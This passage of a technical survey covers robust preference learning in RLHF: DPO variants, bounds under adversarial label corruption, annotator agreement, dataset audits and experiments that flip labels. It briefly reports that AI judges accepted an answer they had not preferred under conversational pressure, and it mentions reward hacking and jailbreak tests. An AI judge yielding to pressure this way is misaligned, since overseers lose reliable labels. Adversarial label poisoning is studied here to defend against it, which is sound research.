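DPO has no such safeguard. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the dataset compares only the first two. One policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.06, 0.03 and 0.91. Both have the same DPO loss, because the loss depends only on the ratio between the first two probabilities. The learner can therefore choose the second policy even if the third answer is terrible. This is why Zhou and colleagues' bound for DPO contains the largest κ of any policy in the class. They cite earlier work that proves such a condition necessary for standard DPO.

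A variant of DPO called χPO removes this requirement by changing the implicit reward from β log u to β(u + log u), where u is the ratio π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The extra term corresponds to adding a chi-squared divergence penalty, which grows much faster than the KL penalty when u is large. Suppose β = 0.1 and the reward of a rare output is overestimated by 0.5. The error raises u + log u by 0.5/0.1 = 5, so an output that should have u = 1 gets u ≈ 4.5 and is about 4.5 times too likely. Under the KL penalty alone, log u rises by 5, which makes the output about 148 times too likely.

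Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Square χPO*, make this method robust to false labels by replacing its logarithmic loss with

(p − z)²,

where p is the predicted probability that the label favours A, and z is 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. This loss never exceeds 1. A label that contradicts a gap of 4 pulls on the gap with a strength of 0.03, compared with 0.98 under the ordinary loss. Unlike the sigmoid loss, the squared loss also preserves the size of the gap, because its average is lowest when p equals the observed share of labels.

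The resulting guarantee holds for general classes of policies, including neural networks, and does not need linear rewards. It requires that the class contain the best policy under the two penalties and that the implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. If the data cover the comparison policy, the lasting error is again of order √ε. This error grows only by a factor of √(1/(1 − 2ρ)), or about 1.6 at ρ = 0.3, if the corruption comes after the privacy flips.

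This guarantee assumes a weaker adversary than the linear analysis does. Each label comes from a bad source with probability ε, and the adversary cannot inspect the dataset and choose which labels to change. A bounded loss limits the influence of each false label but does not make the curve steeper, and the bound contains a factor of e^(2R), where R is the largest possible reward. For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, compared with 150 for 1/γ.

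The factor e^(2R) disappears when policies are evaluated by win rate instead of reward. In *Square χPO*, Zhou and colleagues also study judges who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, so the goal becomes a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. The lasting error is still of order √ε, but the data must cover more than a single policy.

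### Altered outputs as well as labels

Mandal and colleagues let the behaviour that judges compare consist of H steps, and they consider a stronger adversary, which can rewrite both the outputs and the labels in a share ε of the pairs. A rewritten output can have features that distort the whole regression, so this learner does need a defence.

1. The learner estimates how the features vary, using a method that tolerates outliers, and filters out records with extreme features.
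2. It fits the reward parameters and keeps the share 1 − ε of records that are most likely under this fit. It refits on those records and repeats the process until the likelihood barely improves. This is trimmed likelihood.
3. It passes the estimated reward to a robust offline algorithm, such as that of Zhang and colleagues, which computes the policy.

Trimming also removes surprising honest labels. If all pairs had a gap of 5, only 0.7% of honest labels would favour the worse output, and a learner that trims 1% could discard all of them, even though it needs them to estimate the size of the gap.

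With full coverage, the lasting error is nearly proportional to ε. With coverage of a comparison policy, the learner needs pessimism, and the error is of order ε^(1/4), which is 0.18 at ε = 0.1%. To find the least favourable reward parameters, the learner needs the rate at which the best achievable value changes with them. The robust algorithm returns only a policy and an imprecise value, so the learner must estimate this rate from differences between imprecise values, which makes the final error larger. The estimation may also require about 10^14 runs of the algorithm for ten features and one step, ignoring constants. Mandal and colleagues therefore built a second algorithm that also returns the average features of its policy, which give the rate of change directly. This reduces the error to order √ε, which is 0.03 at the same ε, but under a different coverage condition.

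Mandal and colleagues' original bound for full coverage had no factor of 1/γ, which would have meant that comparisons resist attack as well as numeric rewards do. Zhou and colleagues traced its absence to an inequality that points the wrong way. For a pair with reward gap z, the curvature of the loss is

1/(e^(z/2) + e^(−z/2))².

The denominator is always at least 4, so the curvature is at most 1/4. The proof needed the minimum curvature but used 1/4, the maximum. The correct minimum is γ, which brings 1/γ back into the bound.

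The July 2026 revision repairs this step. Its theorem now contains a factor of e^(2L), where L bounds the length of the feature vectors, but the paper's summary table still omits this factor. The repair may also be incomplete. It assumes that reward gaps never exceed L, but the algorithm searches over parameter vectors of length up to √(Hd), which allow larger gaps and hence a smaller slope. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* extends the problem to data on several agents.

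### Choosing what to compare

An online learner can choose its own comparisons. The algorithm of Di and colleagues picks the two outputs with the highest combined estimated reward, plus a bonus if the difference between them is uncertain. It fits the parameters by maximum likelihood with the uncertainty weights that He and colleagues introduced for numeric rewards. When a strong adversary flips at most C labels, the regret is of order

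(d√T + dC)/γ.

Regret here counts the reward lost on both outputs. With ten features, a million rounds and 1,000 flips, each of the two terms was 10,000 for numeric rewards. For preferences with reward gaps of up to 5, each term is about 1.5 million, out of a possible total of 10 million. If the adversary controls a fixed share ε of the rounds, C is εT and the loss per round is dε/γ, the same as for a fixed dataset with the best possible coverage.

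Di and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, including the 1/γ, for a curve that is equally flat everywhere, so that no choice of pairs can help. The proof does not cover the Bradley-Terry curve, which is steep where the reward gap is near zero. A successful learner mostly compares pairs with small gaps, because both outputs are nearly the best. Di and colleagues' second algorithm exploits this by estimating the slope for each pair separately. If B is the largest length of θ, so that reward gaps can reach 2B, the leading term of the algorithm's regret is of order dB^(1.5)√T and no longer grows exponentially with B.

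This improvement appears only after many rounds because the new bound has an additional term that does not depend on T but contains 1/γ². For ten features and gaps of up to 5, this term is about 14 million, more than the largest regret possible in a million rounds. Without corruption, the new bound becomes smaller than the old one only after roughly 100 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

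The corruption term keeps its factor of 1/γ in both algorithms, because a strong adversary can save its flips for the rounds in which the learner compares outputs that are far apart. It is not known whether a better algorithm could avoid this. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) provides the closest published evidence. It studies a learner that chooses one action per round and receives an outcome, such as a click, whose probability follows a curve of this kind. Its upper bound on the corruption term is of order d(1 + 1/γ)C, while its lower bound is only dC. Even a lower bound with 1/γ would not transfer directly, because the paper measures regret in expected clicks, and on the flat part of the curve a large error in the underlying score loses few clicks.

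Kim and colleagues also allow some observations to be more precise than others. For example, a click rate over 1,000 impressions is more reliable than a single click, so a learner would normally give it more weight. But an attacker can falsify either, and the extra weight increases the damage from a falsified click rate. Their algorithm therefore applies uncertainty weights even to very precise observations.

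All these algorithms use the value of C. If C is unknown, Di and colleagues' algorithm uses a guess such as √T. It is then protected against at most that many flips, as with numeric rewards.

### Numeric rewards and preference labels side by side

The table compares the bounds for one-step problems with linear rewards, ignoring constants and logarithms. In the rows for fixed datasets, the adversary alters only the rewards or only the labels. For fixed datasets, the bounds for numeric rewards come from Zhang and colleagues, and those for preferences come from Zhou and colleagues. For online learning, the bounds for numeric rewards come from He and colleagues, and those for preferences from Di and colleagues.

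| Setting | Numeric rewards | Preference labels | Is the factor 1/γ necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset, full coverage, share ε altered: lasting error | ε/ξ | ε/(γξ) | Yes, if the data compare good outputs only with much worse ones |
| Fixed dataset, one policy covered, share ε altered: lasting error | √(κε), apart from factors of d | √(κε)/γ, apart from factors of d | Yes, in the same situation |
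| Online, no corruption: regret | d√T | d√T/γ | Not in the leading term under Bradley-Terry |
| Online, strong adversary, known budget C: added regret | dC | dC/γ | Unknown under Bradley-Terry |
| Online, strong adversary, unknown C, guess of √T | d√T if C is at most √T, otherwise up to order T | d√T/γ if C is at most √T, otherwise up to order T | Unknown under Bradley-Terry |

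## Observation: how often preference labels are wrong, and in what way

The theorems on wrong labels assume a flip rate ρ or a corrupted share ε, but no dataset comes with either number. Researchers estimate them by measuring how often people agree on labels, auditing datasets with models, and testing whether annotators notice a false record of their own choice.

### Agreement between annotators

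Suppose every pair has one right answer, and two people each pick the wrong one with probability ρ, independently of each other. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

a = (1 − ρ)² + ρ².

Solving for the flip rate gives

ρ = (1 − √(2a − 1))/2.

The most cited figure concerns HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on about 63% of pairs. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) takes this to imply 10–15% noise. But if both groups flipped labels independently at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply a flip rate of 24.5%, while rates of 10% to 15% would produce agreement of 75% to 82%. If the researchers were always right, the annotators' flip rate would be 37%.

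Most other projects had higher agreement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites 77% for an early project on summarising text, whose researchers kept in close contact with their annotators. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, and AI judges agreed with each other on more than 90%. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), which compares records of AI agents carrying out tasks, gives Cohen's kappa instead:

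κ = (a − e)/(1 − e),

where e is the agreement expected by chance. If each side of a pair wins half the time, e is 0.5 and κ equals 2a − 1. The paper's values of 0.71 to 0.86 then correspond to an agreement of 86% to 93%.

| Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in Wu's experiment with HH-RLHF labels | 56% | 33% |
| Anthropic's researchers with HH-RLHF annotators | 63% | 25% |
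| Researchers with annotators, summarising text | 77% | 13% |
| Human annotators in *TaP* | Nearly 80% | 11% |
| Human annotators in *Aligning Agents via Planning* | 86% to 93% | 4% to 8% |
| AI judges in *TaP* | Over 90% | About 5% or less |

These flip rates are rough because real labels violate all the assumptions. For example, many pairs have no single right answer. If three quarters of careful people would prefer A and the rest would prefer B, two of them chosen at random would agree 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). The agreement rate for HH-RLHF could therefore occur even if every label were careful.

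People may also make the same errors. If a confident tone leads everyone to choose the wrong answer on 20% of pairs and nobody errs otherwise, agreement is 100% and the formula gives a flip rate of zero. Shared errors may explain part of the high agreement among AI judges. The formula's result is also too low when the flip rate varies across pairs. If the rate is 5% on half the pairs and 35% on the other half, people agree on 72.5% of pairs. The formula then gives a flip rate of 16%, although the average is 20%.

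Published agreement also depends on which labels the developers kept. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of rated answers, the kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality control. The developers collected up to five ratings per answer and kept the three that agreed best. With only two possible labels, this rule would produce perfect agreement even from random guesses, because at least three of any five guesses would match. HelpSteer2's ratings have five levels, so the effect is weaker. Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports a kappa of 0.890. Both datasets use a weighted kappa, which counts close ratings as partial agreement, so the formula above does not apply to them.

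Kappa can also be misleadingly low. In *PairPref* (2026), one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and another accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of pairs, but that is also the agreement expected by chance, so κ is 0. One rejection is too few to tell whether the two would agree on bad pairs.

### Audits of whole datasets

An audit compares existing labels with a second opinion, usually a model's. Researchers have audited HH-RLHF in several ways. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* used Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label if a classifier contradicts it with enough confidence. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on all the labels and counted the pairs where the model scored the rejected answer higher. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) used the language model Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge each pair next to a similar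 pair whose label seemed to contradict it. For *Wait, that's not an option* (2024), three people checked whether 50 preferred answers were accurate.

| Method | Share of HH-RLHF labels or answers in doubt |
|---|---|
| Cleanlab | 39% |
| Reward model trained on the same labels | 25% |
| Gemini, random training pairs | 15% |
| Gemini, random test pairs | 18% |
| People checking preferred answers for accuracy | Over 40% |

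The figures differ because the methods measure different things. The Cleanlab audit covered 321,600 items, exactly twice the number of training pairs in HH-RLHF, which suggests that the classifier judged each answer on its own. If so, an answer that was preferred to a poor one but rejected in favor of a good one would have contradictory labels, even though both were correct.

The same audit flagged 48% of SHP (built from Reddit votes), 6% of UltraFeedback (labelled by an AI judge), 4% of HelpSteer and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF. A classifier that guessed at random would disagree with about half the labels however accurate they were, so SHP's figure may be high because the classifier could not predict the votes. A low figure does not prove that the labels are accurate either, because if an AI judge consistently favours long answers, a classifier trained on its labels learns to do the same and does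 not flag them.

The reward model's 25% disagreement with the labels could also arise without labeling errors. Under Bradley-Terry, even a perfect reward model would disagree with 25% of careful labels if every pair had a reward gap of 1.1. *RLTHF* reports that reversing the disputed labels led to better policies, which suggests that more of the reversals were right than wrong. However, reversing honest minority labels also makes a dataset more consistent, which alone could make training easier.

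*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) infers high label noise in HH-RLHF from how fast reward models' confidence falls as researchers flip more labels. But HH-RLHF also contains many pairs of similar answers, which could also make confidence fall quickly.

Song and colleagues provide the most detailed audit. They show a language model one labelled pair as an example and measure how this changes the probability of the label on a similar pair. They flag pairs with unusually large changes in either direction. Using Gemini as a judge, they found faults in 32% of the flagged training pairs, about twice the rate for random pairs. In some flagged pairs, annotators had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal.

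Two other language models judged the flagged test pairs as a check on Gemini. Any two of the three models agreed on only 60% to 68% of cases, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with the annotators, although the models had more than two verdicts to choose from. All three agreed on 48%. Gemini by itself found 191 errors. At least two of the three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed 38.

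A further test supports the audit without relying on a second judge. Song and colleagues trained a model with DPO on all the data. It ranked the two answers as labelled in 71% of clean pairs but in only 41% of the pairs that Gemini considered wrong, so it had learned the opposite of those labels from the rest of the dataset. Reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 pairs then raised test accuracy from 68.5% to 69.0%. The small gain is unsurprising, since the changes affected about 2% of the dataset.

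The 50 preferred answers that people checked show a problem that flip rates don't measure, which is that both answers to a factual question can be false. The annotator may then correctly choose the less bad one, and reversing the label would not help. However, a sample of 50 has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

### Annotators who do not notice a swapped choice

Wu tested annotators for what psychologists call choice blindness, the failure to notice a false record of one's own choice. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, they saw one answer on a new page under the heading "You selected this response as the better one" and had to justify the choice. In four trials per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. Participants objected in only 18 of the 200 swapped trials, leaving 91% unnoticed.

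The swap came after the choice, so the 91% figure does not measure how often labels are wrong. The experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain a recorded choice would catch few recording errors. Many participants had not forgotten what they chose, however. In 35% of the swapped trials, their reasons matched the answer they had picked, compared with 21% for the answer shown as their choice. Most of the other justifications were too vague to trace to either answer. Nine people never objected but described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, so some of those who stayed silent may have been reluctant to complain.

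Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%. This is probably too narrow, because it treats the 200 trials as independent even though each of the 50 people contributed four, and 39 people missed all four. The sample is also too small to compare different kinds of annotators. Professionals who see both answers throughout might notice more swaps than online workers who see only one on the justification page.

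Wu then tested fifteen language models as judges, on 200 pairs each. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, the experimenter calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six in 4% to 33%. Some relied on rereading their explanation to detect it. When DeepSeek-R1 gave its choice without an explanation, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%.

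Open pressure had a much larger effect. When the experimenter called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the thirteen models with valid data accepted that answer at a median rate of 91%. Developers normally ask an AI judge only once, so these results measure how easily a conversation can sway a judge, not how often its ordinary labels are wrong. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

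### Four causes of wrong labels

The cause of the errors can matter more than their rate. If the 25% error rate implied for HH-RLHF came from random flips, a learner that knew the rate would need about four times as many labels as with clean data. But the bound of Zhou and colleagues would guarantee nothing if an adversary controlled only 3% of the labels, even with ten features, the best possible coverage and reward gaps of up to 1.

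| Cause | Closest corruption model | Does a second annotator reveal it? | Does a model trained on the labels flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Random flips, or instance-dependent noise if some pairs are more tiring | Yes | Often |
| Disagreement in values | None, because there is no single right label | Yes, but it looks like carelessness | It flags the minority's labels |
| Shared bias | Instance-dependent noise, with rates that can exceed one half | No | No, because the model learns the bias |
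| Pipeline bug | Adversary with a small share ε, although nobody chose the errors | Yes, if the second label avoids the faulty step | Often, if the errors are few and obvious |

Careless clicks come closest to the random-flip model. Someone who clicks at random on 10% of pairs mislabels 5% of all pairs, whatever the answers contain. The rate can still drift, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotators whose labels change over time as a common source of error.

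Values can conflict even in a dataset with consistent labels. *Helpful or Safe?* re-scored 500 pairs from UltraFeedback with three automatic scorers. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73% and 75% of pairs, but a scorer trained to judge safety agreed on only 45%. Since 45% is close to chance, the labels are mostly unrelated to what this scorer measures and do not systematically favor unsafe answers. Correcting for a flip rate would not help here, because the labels may accurately record a preference for helpfulness.

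Bias that raters share is harder to detect. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied the assertiveness of model-written answers and found that this changed how many factual errors people perceived. Song and colleagues found top-rated answers in HelpSteer2 that contained invented citations and wrong dates, and suspect that fluent, well-formatted text impressed the raters. When a bias misleads most people, the flip rate on such answers rises above one half.

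Annotators' explanations are weak evidence against shared bias. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify annotators' written reasons for their choices. Only 5.9% mentioned style and 1.4% mentioned flattery or similar factors, which the paper attributes to its instructions to focus on substance. But people may not know what influenced them. Wu cites a classic experiment in which shoppers choosing among four identical pairs of stockings picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none of them mentioned position.

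A pipeline bug caused a scoring error in the UltraFeedback dataset. Developers sorted the dataset by score, read some of the top answers, and found that many with the highest score of 10 had very negative written critiques, according to dvilasuero's documentation for Notus, a language model trained on a corrected version. They traced the problem to about 2,000 examples, which would affect roughly 3% of the dataset's 64,000 or so prompts if each example belongs to a different prompt.

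The Notus developers replaced the faulty overall scores with an average of separate ratings, and this changed the preferred answer in about 50% of cases, most of which the bug had not affected. The figure therefore compares two ways of scoring, although Wu writes that correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples.

A bug that gives the worst answers the best scores mislabels clear-cut pairs. Such errors are the most disruptive kind of wrong label, so bounds for adversarial corruption fit this case better than bounds for random flips.

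### Disagreement as information or as noise

Annotators often disagree even after quality control. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found opposing preferences in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, excluding pairs on which no annotator had more than a slight preference. Whether to train a reward model on such disagreement or remove it from the data depends on its source.

One argument for keeping it is that a single "correct" label can hide a choice between values. In an example from Pan and colleagues, one answer offers practical help and the other offers comfort. They acknowledge that neither quality is always more important, yet their method treats practical help as the true preference and votes for comfort as noise. A developer who removes those votes is choosing whose preference counts. Removing doubtful labels also may not improve accuracy. The survey mentioned above reports that excluding low-confidence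 samples generally did not help in the early summarisation work.

The opposing argument is that some labels express no preference at all. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for people who had rated the same or similar content more than once on a 100-point scale. These repeated ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in the PRISM dataset and 36% in PluriHarms. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another rated the harm of two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100 and 0. Differences in values between people cannot explain these inconsistencies, because each occurs within one person's ratings.

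Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that this inconsistency is more than ordinary noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm 13 points higher on average, and excluding the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Carelessness could explain part of this. Random ratings average about 50, so they lower the scores of very harmful content, and someone who rates almost everything at 100 is automatically consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks.

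Asking the same people to label the same pairs again would help separate random errors from stable differences between people. Suppose two people agree on 63% of pairs. If each person repeats their own earlier choice 95% of the time, random errors are rare, and most of the disagreement comes from stable differences. If they repeat it only 63% of the time, the labels show no stable differences, and the disagreement comes from carelessness or from pairs that are too close to call. The test would miss shared bias, because a biased annotator makes the same mistake twice. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the most widely used preference datasets lack the repeated ratings this test needs.

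## Experiments: adding label errors to preference data

Nobody knows exactly which labels in a public preference dataset are wrong, so researchers usually create the errors themselves. They take an existing dataset, treat its labels as correct and reverse a known share of them. They then train a reward model or a policy on the altered data and compare it with one trained on the original labels, using test pairs with unaltered labels.

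Experimenters can control exactly which errors they add, but not those already present. If 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF are wrong, as annotator agreement might suggest, reversing 16% of all labels at random raises the share of wrong labels to 33% rather than 41%, because some reversals correct existing errors. The test labels contain existing errors too, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of them.

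### Accuracy and reward gaps under random flips

Besides testing annotators, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training labels. Wu trained DeBERTa (86 million parameters) with five random seeds at each rate and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion) with three, then tested the models on 8,552 pairs.

DeBERTa's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it scored the preferred answer higher, stayed above 61% up to a flip rate of 30% and fell to chance only at 50%. The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. On a curve Wu fitted to the results, the gap halves at a flip rate of 16% for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma.

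The theory of random flips predicts this pattern, because such flips shrink the gaps between directly compared outputs but keep their order. In a Bradley-Terry model with unlimited data, a flip rate of 25% would halve a very small gap, and a rate of 19% would halve a gap of 2.20. Gemma's 33% is above this range. One possible reason is that Wu trained for a single pass through the data, which may not minimize a network's loss. The 33% is also interpolated, since Wu tested no flip rate between 30% and 50%. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more errors, but the two networks differ in architecture as well as size.

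A nearly constant accuracy can conceal many changes in individual rankings.

| Labels flipped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy | Test pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of the labels flipped, the reward model went from right to wrong on about 6% of the test pairs and from wrong to right on about 5%, so most of the changes cancelled out. The flips probably did not cause all of these changes, because two clean models trained with different seeds would also disagree on some pairs.

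The correlation between an answer's score and its length also rose, from 0.16 without flips to 0.29 at a flip rate of 30%. Wu highlights a value of 0.39 at 50%, but that is a rank correlation, and the comparable figure is 0.15. Labels flipped half the time contain no information about the answers, so any remaining preference for length cannot come from them.

Statistical tests can detect the damage if a clean model is available for comparison, but developers with only one noisy dataset don't have one. One such test detected the damage in 64% of comparisons when 10% of labels were flipped, and in every comparison when 20% were flipped.

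### Close calls and clear-cut pairs

Wu also reversed the labels of only the 30% of training pairs with the smallest reward gaps and, in a separate condition, only the 30% with the largest. Errors on close pairs did far more harm. They nearly eliminated the average reward gap in both networks, whereas errors on clear-cut pairs left it largely intact. After errors on close pairs, DeBERTa ranked 40% of the test pairs differently from the clean model, compared with 23% after errors on clear-cut pairs.

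Under the Bradley-Terry model, one would expect the opposite of this. If the true gap between two answers is 0.2, careful judges pick the better one 55% of the time, and reversing all the labels on such pairs lowers that share only to 45%. For a gap of 3, the share falls from 95% to 5%. Wu's argument that close pairs contribute most of the learning signal holds for correct labels, but flipped labels have the largest effect on clear-cut pairs.

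Experiments by Xu and colleagues are also evidence against Wu's result. They trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, with DPO on two datasets and measured its win rate, or how often an AI judge preferred its answers to those of the same model before preference training. With 10% of labels flipped, the win rate fell from 67% to 60% on UltraFeedback. On HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with much larger differences between preferred and rejected answers, it fell from 87% to 34%. The datasets differ in other ways, so this is not a direct test. Still, Wu's result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it to decide which labels to check first.

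### Choosing the best of many answers

Wu used best-of-N selection to test whether faulty reward models lead to worse outputs. In this method, a language model writes N answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and had each reward model pick from the first 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64. A "gold" judge then scored the chosen answers.

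Choosing answers with the clean reward model raised the gold score by 0.335 over choosing at random. The gain shrank as the flip rate rose and vanished at 50%. The scores that the faulty models gave their chosen answers still rose with N, even at 50% flips. Any scoring rule would produce this increase, because the highest of 64 random numbers is usually larger than the highest of eight. A developer who watches only the reward model's scores therefore cannot tell whether the answers are improving.

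The gold judge was the clean reward model itself, not people. The experiment therefore measures how far the faulty models' choices depart from the clean model's, and any bias all the models share, such as a preference for long answers, counts as quality. The gain of 0.335 is also inflated, because in that case the clean model both chose the answers and judged them. Best-of-N only selects from existing outputs, so it puts less optimization pressure on a reward model than reinforcement learning does, as Wu acknowledges.

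### Control tasks with a known return

Simulated control tasks avoid the problem of the judge because the true reward is programmed, so experimenters can measure how much of it the final policy earns. They hide this reward from the learner. A scripted teacher uses it to compare short clips of a simulated robot's behaviour, and the learner trains a reward model on the teacher's labels.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark whose scripted teachers make human-like mistakes. Some reverse a fixed share of their labels, as in the theory of random flips. Others err more often when two clips are nearly equal. Short-sighted teachers give too much weight to the end of a clip. They are the hardest case for a loss correction, because their errors depend on what happens in the clips and repeating a question gives the same answer.

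*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) was designed for learning from teachers who mislabel some preferences. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors, so a label with a high loss early in training is suspect. RIME uses the loss to separate trustworthy labels from doubtful ones. But the early reward model is unreliable, and a correct label for an unfamiliar kind of behaviour can have as high a loss as a wrong label.

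Success in these tasks shows that a method can recover the true reward from faulty labels. The result may not carry over to language, though, because a walking robot's reward is usually a short formula.

### Remedies tested on language data

*Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024) assumes that only a few labels are wrong. Each label gets its own correction δ, and training minimises

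−log σ(z + δ) + λ|δ|,

where z is the reward gap in favour of the labelled output. The penalty λ keeps most corrections at zero. A little calculus shows what happens to the rest. If z is below log((1 − λ)/λ), the best δ raises the sum z + δ to exactly that value, and the label's pull on the reward model is then λ. With λ = 0.5, a label that contradicts a gap of 4 has a pull of 0.5 instead of 0.98, while labels that agree with the current ranking count as usual. The correction therefore works as a cap on each label's influence. Many wrong labels pointing in the same direction can still outweigh the correct ones.

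Four newer methods make different assumptions.

- FA-DPO, the method of Xu and colleagues, estimates a flip rate for each pair from features such as length and corrects the DPO loss accordingly.
- SelectiveRM, from *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, leaves out the labels that fit worst with those of similar answers.
- CleanRM, by Pan and colleagues, uses a small set of clean labels to estimate the flip rates.
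- The Bayesian non-negative reward model (BNRM) changes the reward model and leaves the loss for wrong labels as it is. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build the score from many features that can never be negative, each with a weight that cannot be negative either. Training pushes most features and weights towards zero and treats both as uncertain. The aim is to prevent the score from relying on many weak cues such as length.

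The table gives one typical result for each. SelectiveRM and CleanRM learn from ratings of single answers, converted to "good" or "bad". Their papers report R², the share of the variation in the test labels that the predictions explain. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than always predicting the average, and a negative R² means they are worse.

| Source | Method | Model and data | Labels flipped | Plain training | Best competing method | New method |
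|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | FA-DPO | Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 20%, depending on the pair | 73.9% accuracy | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* | SelectiveRM | Llama 3 reward model, PKU-SafeRLHF | 20% in each class | R² of 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Duan and colleagues | BNRM | Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback | 25% | 66.0% accuracy | 71.1% | 71.8% |
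| Pan and colleagues | CleanRM | Llama 3 reward model, PKU-SafeRLHF | At rates that depend on the answer | R² of 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

All four clearly beat plain training, but their lead over the best competitor is usually small. The rows cannot be compared with each other because the models, data and errors differ.

BNRM's gains may have little to do with label errors, since the method seems to improve the reward model whether or not anyone has added them. On held-out Unified-Feedback pairs, it raised accuracy over plain training by 5.8 points with 25% of labels flipped and by 5.4 points with the original labels. With 400,000 training pairs, the gain was 4.9 points in both cases. BNRM did help more with noisy labels in one test on RewardBench, a benchmark of unfamiliar comparisons, where the gain for Gemma 2 2B grew from 4.0 points with the original labels to 13.1 with flips. Label smoothing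 reached 65.7% accuracy on Unified-Feedback with flips, slightly below plain training at 66.0%.

Duan and colleagues' results also give a rough check on how much extra data compensates for flips. Under the theory for linear models, a learner with the unbiased loss needs four times as many labels if 25% are flipped at random. With plain training, Gemma 2B reached 69.5% on 400,000 noisy pairs and 68.8% on 40,000 original ones, while Gemma 2 2B reached 74.5% on both. Ten times the data was about enough to make up for the errors, even without a correction.

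The choice of R² matters for SelectiveRM and CleanRM because R² depends on the scale of the predictions as well as their ranking. Suppose half of all answers are good and a model learns from labels of which 20% are flipped, so it predicts 0.8 for every good answer and 0.2 for every bad one. It ranks every good answer above every bad one, but its R² against the correct labels is 0.84 instead of 1. Some of a method's gain in R² can therefore come from restoring the scale of the predictions rather than from ranking answers better. Accuracy ignores the scale, even though it affects how strongly the reward influences a policy.

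A larger model did not make up for faulty labels in these experiments. On PKU-SafeRLHF with 20% of the labels flipped, plain training on top of Qwen2.5-72B gave an R² of 0.69, while SelectiveRM reached 0.74 with the 7-billion-parameter version. CleanRM with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.78, while plain training of the 70-billion-parameter version scored 0.67.

Both papers also used their reward models to train policies for 20 update steps, then tested the policies on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce harmful content. On the HarmBench jailbreak test, SelectiveRM raised the share of safe answers from 73% to 75% for Qwen2.5-7B. CleanRM raised it from 67% to 79% for Qwen3-8B, where SelectiveRM reached 73%. An AI judge decided which answers were safe and counted every refusal as a success, so a model that refused all requests would score 100%. Pan and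 colleagues kept training this short partly to avoid overoptimisation, so the results give little evidence of how the reward models would perform in longer training.

### When the errors depend on the example

Xu and colleagues tested label smoothing and the unbiased loss, which both assume a uniform flip rate, on label errors that depend on the pair. They scored each pair on features such as length and flipped the label of every pair above a threshold, so all labels in one region of the data were wrong. The table gives the accuracy of Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback.

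| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2% | 61.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% | 51.9% |
| Conservative DPO (label smoothing) | 67.2% | 62.6% | 59.0% | 56.7% | 53.9% |
| Robust DPO (unbiased loss) | 70.1% | 65.9% | 61.7% | 56.9% | 47.7% |
| FA-DPO | 73.1% | 67.2% | 69.8% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

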